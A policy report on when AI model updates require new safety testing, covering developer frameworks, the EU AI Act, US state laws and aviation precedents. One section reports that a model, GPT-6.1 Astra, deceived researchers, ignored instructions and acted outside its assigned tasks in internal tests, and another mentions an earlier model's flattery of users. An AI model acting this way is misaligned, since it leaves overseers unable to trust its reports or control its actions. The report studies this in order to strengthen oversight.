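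Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment of a model if automated tests showed progress equivalent to a 4-fold rise in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, dropped both triggers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also started with numerical thresholds and later abandoned them.

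| Developer | Early numerical rule | Main triggers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every 4-fold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months (2023) | A report every 3 to 6 months, plus a separate analysis of any significantly more capable or riskier model |
| OpenAI | Every rise of more than 2-fold in effective compute (2023) | Any new or updated deployment that might reach a danger level its existing safeguards don't cover |
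| Google DeepMind | Every 6-fold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Each new frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

Developers have good reasons to stop relying on training compute to decide when to retest, since it misses enhancements made after release. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had built more automated tests to keep up with more frequent improvements. But the companies gave up a rule that outsiders could check. Anthropic could admit to being three days late only because its policy set a limit of "three months". A rule that applies when a model is "significantly more capable" sets no date that a company could be shown to have missed.

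### Anthropic's rules

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. Each report describes the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It explains what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

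Two events call for a separate analysis between reports. One is the release of a model that Anthropic considers significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The other is a finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, either by acting against the company's intentions or by automating research. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish, counted from when it reaches its conclusion, which may be some time after staff start using the model.

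The wider risk analysis of a release that Anthropic considers minor can wait for the next report. If the release comes out the day after one report's coverage date, the wait could be about seven months, with up to 30 days until that report appears and then six months until the next. Anthropic also publishes system cards, which describe a model and its test results at release, so some information is available sooner.

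Anthropic compares a new model with those whose risks it has analysed "in a prior Risk Report, System Card, or other public artifact". If each small release gets a system card with a short risk analysis, the reference point moves forward each time, and a long series of small gains might never count as significant. Aviation authorities proposed a fixed reference design to stop aircraft growing through small steps like this. Anthropic's regular reports limit the problem because they cover every released model, whatever triggered its last analysis.

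Unlike a type certificate, Anthropic's policy applies new requirements to models that have already been released. When Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, the next Risk Report had to assess all its released models against the new wording. The weakness is that Anthropic rewrites the requirements it is judged against. It issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July.

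Version 3 was looser in one important respect. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In Version 3, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to those recommendations alone. It describes a collective action problem in which, if one careful developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

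Critics were not persuaded. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle was flexibility. The collective action argument is serious, but Anthropic could have raised it just as easily in 2023, when it made the promise. In April 2026, the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

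Other parts became stricter. Anthropic must now have an outside organisation review a Risk Report if the report covers models above its threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request a review in other cases and must approve the reviewer. In each report, Anthropic must also consider whether the decisions it has made since the previous report to use new models internally still seem reasonable.

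### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It applies to new frontier models. It also applies to changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights, if the earlier reports no longer apply. It covers an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability.

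That last condition is slightly circular, because a developer has to test an update to find out whether the increase was unexpected. The framework addresses this with early-warning tests that take few resources. OpenAI runs automated evaluations often and follows them with "deep dives" by experts where needed.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework loosened the conditions for release. Fortune reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also removed political persuasion from the framework and left it to the terms of service. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, preferred the new structure and its attention to misaligned models used inside the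 company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked, so the document was not much of a commitment.

OpenAI has added requirements since the Hugging Face breach. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, cites that breach and early evidence about the company's next model, Astra, as two signs of growing risk. OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. As Constantin reported, it also made new monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its more capable models. The monitoring checks every token, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost.

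The framework still governed the decision on Astra. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model to do so. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards. The conclusion came at least two weeks after the public warning, a rough indication of how long testing can take even when a company treats the question as urgent.

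A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, explains how the company intends to comply with European and Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if a new integration increases the risk. These triggers are clearer than the Preparedness Framework's, and they came with legal duties.

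### Google DeepMind's rules

Google DeepMind built its framework around early-warning evaluations. Each has an alert threshold set low enough that the model should not reach a dangerous level of capability (a "critical capability level") before the next round of tests. This follows the same reasoning as the margin calculation. The first version, from May 2024, also gave a testing interval of 6-fold growth in effective compute. With that interval, the margin would need to be well above 6 to leave any room for delay or missed capability. The second version, from February 2025, did not specify an interval and said that Google might test more often if progress made the buffer inadequate.

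The September 2025 version of Google's AI safety framework requires a risk assessment before the first external release of a frontier model. A later version of the same model needs another assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Google reasons that such a change may undermine the earlier justification for accepting the risk, which is similar to the reasoning behind the FAA's "assumptions used for certification". iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that the same revision added harmful manipulation to the list of dangers and extended oversight of internal deployments.

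Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, adds a new type of capability level, a governance section and a higher security standard against insiders and well-funded criminals. An analysis of the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new type of capability level and the higher security standard but found the governance section thin. It also criticised the framework for still depending on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

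### Models that never leave the company

Early safety policies focused on testing a model before release, much as aviation authorities focus on checking an aircraft before it carries passengers. That made sense when an unreleased model only answered its developers' questions. Companies now give unreleased models access to their code and let them carry out research, so a model can do harm before any release decision, as in the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test.

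Anthropic's policy covers an internal model if the company decides that it poses significantly more risk than earlier ones. The policy also automatically covers any model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The August Risk Report describes a review that takes place before internal deployment. Google's September 2025 revision extended coverage to large internal deployments where a model could speed up AI research.

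OpenAI's stated aims go further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and says they probably cannot yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different protections for three stages: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and defences against misuse at release.

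An early trigger for retesting is more useful here than a precise one. The margin calculation assumes that testing happens while the model is still harmless, but a developer that waits until the model is finished will already have let it act inside the company for weeks or months.

### When experts disagree about a threshold

The vaguer rules depend on the company recognising that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a good way to handle an unreliable trigger, because the report no longer depends on a judgement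 that is hard to make.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR had seen a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Specialists can evidently disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when they have much the same evidence.

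The threshold itself is part of the difficulty. One way AI can cross it is by doubling the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, effective compute rises 9-fold in a normal year and would rise 81-fold in a year at double the rate. Developers need months of data to recognise such a change, which also leaves them less time to respond. A 6-fold margin would last almost ten months at the normal rate but less than five at double the rate. A trigger that responds to acceleration is therefore likely to be late just when developers need to test more often.

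### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two related models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, but shelved the release in late September. Gangwar (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, told reporters that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

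The model had the version number of a small update and came only weeks after its predecessor. A developer that reused the GPT-6 Astra results for those reasons would have missed the problem. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI was running new tests on updates, and that a bad result could stop a commercially important product.

It also shows a limit of the margin calculation, which only covers capability. Capability tends to rise along a trend, so a developer can estimate how far it will get before the next test. Nobody has a comparable trend for deception. A change in training rewards can make a new version behave worse than the last one, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery. A wide capability margin doesn't protect against that, so developers have to test behaviour on every version.

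OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. It said that month that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

### Fast releases and missing reports

Google kept up a faster pace that autumn. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, or one about every 16 days. A month-long expert evaluation cannot fit between releases that close together. Google would have to test several models at once, start well before each launch, or reuse results from a closely related model.

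None of these is necessarily careless. If effective compute doubles every three months, it grows about 1.5-fold in seven weeks, so Anthropic's old 4-fold rule would not have required any new tests during the series. The number of releases matters less than how different the models are. But reusing results is safe only if someone has checked that the models are similar, and the GPT-6.1 Astra tests show the risk of assuming it.

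Companies have sometimes released a model without publishing a new report. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available but did not publish its model card, a summary of the model and its tests, until some weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already done safety testing and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. Its spokesperson said GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model.

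Both replies depend on how the company labelled its model. OpenAI's is the better argument, because a model well behind the frontier adds little new danger and a full report on every such release would take testers away from riskier ones. But outsiders need some test results to check that the label is right. "Experimental" is a weaker excuse for a model that members of the public can already use, because the risk depends on what the model can do and who has access to it. In both cases, nobody outside the company could examine its tests at the time, but that doesn't show that the company skipped them.

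A developer can also slow down to allow time for testing. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported an initial delay of six weeks and quoted Amodei as saying that he could extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic's policy no longer required it to pause.

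## When the law treats an updated AI system as a new one

Companies can rewrite their own triggers for retesting, but not the law. Legislators, however, have to define in advance how much an AI system must change before it counts as a new one. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does this separately for AI systems with high-risk uses and for general-purpose models. The laws of California and New York address the narrower question of when the developer of an updated model must publish a new report.

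### Two tests for a substantial modification

High-risk systems include many AI components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, and systems for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Before selling one, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

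Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines a substantial modification as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that meets one of two tests. Schnurr explains these tests in his paper for CERRE. A change meets the compliance test if it affects whether the system complies with the high-risk requirements, and it meets the purpose test if it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

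The word "affects" is too broad, because an update that makes a system more accurate also affects how well it meets the accuracy requirement, and nobody wants to discourage such updates. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, makes the test broader still by including changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Schnurr turns to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's guide to EU product law, which treats a change as substantial roughly when it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. A pure improvement would then not be substantial. But a retrained model is often more accurate on average and less accurate for some group of people, so providers will still have to argue about whether many updates are substantial.

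After a substantial modification, the Act requires the provider to assess the system again, even if the only user is the customer who already has it. The Blue Guide lets the provider skip tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect, much as aviation authorities apply their newest rules only to altered parts and affected areas. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, most providers of systems with listed purposes, including recruitment and education, check their own compliance, so they can release an update without an outside body examining the new assessment.

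Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn in use does not count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Updates that engineers install by hand can also fall outside the definition, which covers only changes that the provider had not foreseen or planned.

This resembles the FDA's change plans for medical devices, except that the FDA reads a plan before authorising it. A provider of recruitment software both writes and assesses its own plan. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start but spares the provider and its customers later reassessments.

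### A recruitment tool that keeps changing

Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys an AI system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, a purpose for which the vendor has assessed it. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion. The department gives the system performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the model, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification, because the purpose, data and functions have all changed and the vendor planned for none of these changes.

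He then changes one thing in the example at a time and leaves most of the resulting cases undecided. The table gives the most likely answers.

| Change | Who makes it | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion decisions, with new data and video analysis | Retailer | Probably |
| The same tool for every job the retailer advertises | Retailer | Unclear: the purpose is still recruitment, but the tool now affects more people and kinds of work |
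| Retraining on the latest 12 months of applications | Retailer | Probably not, if the assessment allowed for it and the results stay within its limits |
| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer, through the vendor's settings | Unclear: nobody has changed the code or the training data, but the risk may have changed |
| A newer general-purpose model inside the tool | Vendor | It depends on whether the assessment allowed for the replacement |

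Whether a retrained model counts as a planned change depends heavily on the wording of the original documents. Suppose the vendor's assessment allows monthly retraining as long as the percentages of equally qualified men and women who are shortlisted differ by no more than 5 points. A retrained version that shortlists 31 per cent of the men and 28 per cent of the women is within the plan, but a later version that shortlists 33 and 24 per cent is outside it, because the gap is 9 points. If the vendor had written only that customers could retrain the model every month, the retailer could argue that the second version was planned too.

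Changing the scoring weights could cause harm even though the retailer only adjusts settings that the vendor supplied. For example, a heavier weight on unbroken employment could move parents who had taken leave to the bottom of the list. The vendor could prevent most of the uncertainty by testing the full range of settings it will allow before sale and blocking all others.

Replacing the underlying model is harder to plan for. The new model may read CVs better, but the vendor's evidence on accuracy and bias comes from the old one, and every score could change at once. A useful plan would list the tests that any replacement has to pass, because a plan that only mentioned "future models" would cover systems that did not exist when the vendor made its assessment.

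### Who becomes responsible for the change

In the promotion example, the retailer made the change, so it becomes the provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* treats a customer or other third party as the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. The retailer would have to assess software that it did not build.

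The vendor stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the retailer. Under amendments made in July 2026, it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing where these are relevant. A vendor can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, also made breaches of the duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

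The rules on communication are weaker. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A vendor that serves many customers over the internet may also be unable to monitor what they all do with its product. It could therefore send a routine update to a retailer whose system no longer resembles the one the vendor tested.

### Systems that nobody has assessed for a purpose

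The tests for a substantial modification compare a changed system with the version that was assessed, but a general-purpose chatbot normally has no assessed version to compare against. Schnurr concludes that the method cannot apply to general-purpose systems in the same way.

One case is still straightforward. If a company licenses a chatbot and writes a prompt template for turning a job description and a batch of CVs into a ranked shortlist, it has changed the chatbot's purpose. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, even though the model is unchanged.

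But suppose the company gives the same chatbot to all its employees as an assistant. HR staff use it to summarise CVs but rank the candidates themselves. Some later ask it to compare the candidates' skills and experience systematically. The chatbot now considerably influences who gets an interview, though no manager decided to use it for recruitment. University lecturers create a similar problem when they ask a chatbot for sample answers and mark exams by hand against them. Treating all such uses as a change of purpose would turn many ordinary employers and universities into providers, but requiring a formal decision would let companies avoid the high-risk rules by never making one.

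Agents make responsibility even harder to assign. A developer may add tools and planning to a chatbot, and the chatbot may then sort job applications as one step in a larger task. Article 25 makes whoever modifies a system's intended purpose responsible, but here the system took on the new purpose by itself.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would help establish what a general-purpose system is for. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission would look at the provider's instructions, contracts and advertising. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system would count as high-risk. Banning a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's marketing promoted that use.

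This would stop providers from selling a product for every use without accepting responsibility for any specific one. It would not fully solve the baseline problem. An advertisement can establish that a system is meant for recruitment, but engineers also need to know how accurate the system was before an update to tell whether the update made it worse. They can measure this for recruitment, but not for every use of a general-purpose system, because nobody has a complete list of those uses.

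It is also unclear when an update counts as released. Developers often give an unfinished version to a random group of users and compare their reactions with those of everyone else. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions". For high-risk systems, it permits such testing under rules that include a test plan and the informed consent of the people involved. Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. At a service the size of ChatGPT in April 2025, a trial on 1 per cent of weekly users would involve 5 million people. It is hard to justify exempting a trial that large as pre-release research. But if every small trial counted as a release, developers would have less chance to find faults before an update reached everyone.

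### Later dates and an exemption for older systems

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The July 2026 regulation moved their start to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Until those are ready, providers have little detailed guidance on how to comply, and even less on whether an update affects their compliance.

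The European Union exempts systems already on the market when its rules start, until their design changes significantly. If a company has lawfully sold one unit by the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Slaughter and May pointed out in the spring that the cut-off was still August 2026, which would have excluded systems launched during the delay. The final text moves the cut-off to the postponed start dates, so a vendor could release a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell that version for years. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they are unchanged.

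As with old aircraft, the exemption gives owners a reason to leave a design alone, even when an update would make it safer. But many AI vendors update their products too often to keep the exemption for long. How soon they lose it depends on what counts as a "significant" change. Another recital in the Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification. The definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment, but an exempt system never had one, so even routine retraining could count as unplanned under a literal reading.

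The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, but had not yet done so when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. Its May draft covers only which systems are high-risk. Schnurr recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical software already does. Another model is the draft guidance for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law with a very similar definition of substantial modification. Under that draft, companies should consider whether a software update opens new routes of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks.

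Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, but he suggests that providers periodically check whether a series of them together amounts to a substantial modification. He warns that this would add to the compliance burden. Aviation's experience with the 737 suggests that the burden is worth accepting, at least for systems that change often, and the check would take little work if the provider kept the original test set and reran it.

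### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which sets duties for the companies that develop them. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Act does not address who must comply when another company modifies or fine-tunes such a model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute to fill this gap. An outside company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. The threshold is indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP),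 or basic arithmetic steps, to train it.

Outsiders often don't know how much compute a developer used. According to the law firm Freshfields, those who cannot estimate it should use one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that any later training by the original developer, before or after release, belongs to the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. The developer could use more compute on later training than on the original run and still legally have one model, whereas an outsider could create a new one with identical training. This distinction is a sensible way to allocate duties, because the developer is already responsible for the model throughout its life, but it does not identify which changes are dangerous.

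Figures from research on post-release enhancements show how poorly the threshold can measure capability. Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which sets an outsider's threshold at 10²⁵. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, which here is under 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or less than 3 per cent of the threshold. Suppose also that it produces a compute-equivalent gain of 5, a level that most of the enhancements reviewed by Davidson and colleagues exceeded. On the tests concerned, the modified model then performs like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching that level through ordinary training would have taken another 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 12 times the threshold.

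The gap in cost is just as wide. One-third of the estimated cost of GPT-4's training compute is about $16.7 million, while typical fine-tuning would cost less than $500,000. Better prompts and tools need no training compute, so they cannot cross the threshold no matter how much capability they add.

The rule can also apply to harmless changes. A company that used 40 per cent of the original compute to teach a model several rare languages would cross the threshold, even if the training added no dangerous ability. On a plain reading, though, two companies could modify the same model one after the other, each using 30 per cent of the original compute, without either becoming a provider.

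The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but prefers it for now because companies can estimate it fairly easily. It may switch to other criteria later. The Commission also defends the high threshold in its answers to common questions, saying that most companies can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. Those that cross it need to document only their own changes and new training data. These are good reasons to spare small businesses paperwork, but they do not make the threshold a reliable way to find risky modifications. The guidelines are also not binding on the courts.

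### Keeping a model's safety report up to date

The original developer's duties continue for as long as the model is on the market, whether or not an update crosses a threshold. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused.

For each model with systemic risk, a signatory sends a safety report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to justify the developer's decision that the risks are acceptable. The developer must update it when there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives several examples:

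- further training, new tools or more computing time per answer has materially changed what the model can do;
- people are using the model differently, or have built it into different systems;
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred, including one with a similar model;
- new findings cast doubt on the earlier tests, or better tests have become available.

A developer making a deliberate change must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it on the market within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed.

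This is a better trigger than the one-third rule, because it covers tools and computing time as well as training. Under the Code, new knowledge can also reopen a report even if nobody has changed the model, which the tests for substantial modification do not allow. The report also provides a rough baseline for a general-purpose model, since the AI Office can compare each version's results and reasoning with the last. But it covers only the severe risks in the Code, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, so an employer could not use it to find out whether an update had made the model less fair to job applicants.

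The trigger also depends on the developer noticing that its justification no longer holds. To reduce this dependence, the Code requires lighter tests at points the developer defines in advance, for example by time, training compute or level of user access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to fine developers that neglect these duties.

The EU also treats older general-purpose models more strictly than older high-risk systems. A model released before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, whether or not the developer has changed it.

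### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the first training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ for later training would pass the threshold.

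A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The state does not approve models, so there is no approval to reopen.

The Act does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. It must then follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This is an improvement on voluntary frameworks, which a company can ignore, but the company still chooses the threshold. A developer that set a very high threshold could comply with the Act and rarely publish anything about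 its updates, though critics could at least read its definition and compare it with competitors' definitions.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and its language about new and substantially modified models is much the same. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer cheaply trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. A fixed sum is easier to apply than a share of someone else's training compute, but as computing gets cheaper, increasingly capable models would fall below it.

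### Proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The boundary between an update and a new model would then matter far more than it does in California, where the result of misjudging it is a late report. If every version needed approval, the regulator would have had to make four decisions about Google's models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. Requiring approval only for new models would give developers a strong reason to call a large change an update. A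 workable approval law would probably need at least a partial version of the FDA's change plans, so that a regulator could authorise a series of similar versions together.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine a model during development. Less would then depend on what the company called the result. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would address many small updates more directly than testing each one. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If effective compute doubled every three months, as in the earlier illustration, it would grow 64-fold in that time.

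Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would provide for evaluations but set no binding federal safety standards. Evaluators could find that an update had made a model more dangerous, but they would have no binding federal standard to measure the model against.

### Regulating the developer

All these laws have to distinguish one version of a model from the next. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, that lawmakers should focus on the company instead. They would apply the main duties to developers that spend very large sums on AI research and development, for example, at least $1 billion a year. A regulator could then examine how the company tests its models, protects them from theft and uses them internally.

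The case for supervising AI companies as well as their models rests partly on the fact that training compute is becoming a weaker measure of risk. Many risks also arise from what a company does before it releases anything, and some are not tied to any one model. For example, a spy could steal a new training method. Bank regulators already do something similar, supervising a bank's overall finances and controls as well as particular loans.

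The approach has a practical advantage for updates because a company that released 20 versions in a year would have the same duties throughout, and would gain nothing by describing a new model as an update. The regulator could check whether the company had a sound process for deciding what to retest and had followed it. Small firms that fine-tune a model for a narrow use would stay outside the rules.

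The most obvious objection is that a spending threshold would miss small firms that spend little on research but can fine-tune a powerful open model and make it more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers may need other triggers if dangerous capabilities become cheap to develop. A developer could also stay under the threshold by dividing its research among several companies, unless the law counted their spending together.

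An experienced company can also produce a bad version, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that flattered users and Boeing did with MCAS. Supervising the company would have helped in these cases only if the supervisors had also examined each change closely.

California's law already combines the two approaches, with extra duties for companies above a revenue threshold and reports for particular models. This is sensible because a regulator that supervises the whole company can learn of a change early, and a test of the specific version can show what the change did. The law's weak point is still that each large developer defines "substantially modified" for itself.

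## Reviewing systems already in service

Most legal tests for requiring a new report or assessment apply when a product changes. But engineers can also learn that an unaltered product was never as safe as they thought. Someone then has to reopen its approval, even if the approval holder would rather not. The FAA did this for most of the US airliner fleet after the loss of TWA flight 800.

### The fuel tanks of TWA flight 800

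On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747 exploded shortly after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. Boeing had built it in 1971, and it had flown about 93,000 hours. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-100*, which summarises the findings of the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), fuel vapour had exploded in the nearly empty centre tank. The NTSB never established what ignited the vapour, but the most likely cause it found was a short circuit outside the tank that put a high voltage on the fuel gauge's wires, combined with a hidden fault in the gauge inside the tank.

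Designers had always assumed that the vapour in a tank could burn, so they relied on keeping out every source of ignition. They had shown that the gauge's probes, which normally ran on a few volts, could withstand several thousand without sparking. Since the parts seemed explosion-proof, nobody scheduled regular inspections of them. Engineers expected a faulty gauge to stop working before it became dangerous.

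The results of those voltage tests held only for clean probes. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review* (2001) describes later tests in which the gaps of a probe contained metal debris or sulphide deposits, which build up from sulphur in the fuel. With this contamination, a fault elsewhere on the aircraft could supply enough voltage to cause an arc.

Industry teams inspected the tanks of more than 800 aircraft. Inspections after the accident found rivets and metal shavings in 747 tanks. On one 747 still in service, six of the eight probes that inspectors removed had corroded or damaged wiring. The FAA also had nine reports of wires arcing to the metal tubes around them on 737s with more than 50,000 flight hours. In one case the arc had burned through into the tank.

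### What SFAR 88 required and what it missed

Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 88, or SFAR 88, took effect in June 2001. It covered turbine-powered airliners that could carry at least 30 passengers or 7,500 pounds of payload. All holders of type certificates for these aircraft, or of supplemental certificates for modifications that could affect their fuel tanks, had to re-examine the fuel tank system and write maintenance instructions for it. For this system, they had to apply the new ignition rules written for future designs instead of the rules under which the aircraft were originally certified. Their reports were due by 6 December 2002.

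The FAA relaxed the rule before that deadline. It had told manufacturers to design a fix for every departure from the new standard. But it orders owners to install a fix only if it finds an unsafe condition, and failing to meet a newer rule is not enough. The FAA's *Equivalent Safety Provisions for Fuel Tank System Fault Tolerance Evaluations (SFAR 88)* (2002) explains that companies would have paid to develop changes that nobody had to make. The FAA therefore let them show an equivalent level of safety instead, for example by making the vapour less flammable. This was sensible, because comparing an old design with a new standard will always reveal differences, and someone still has to decide which are dangerous.

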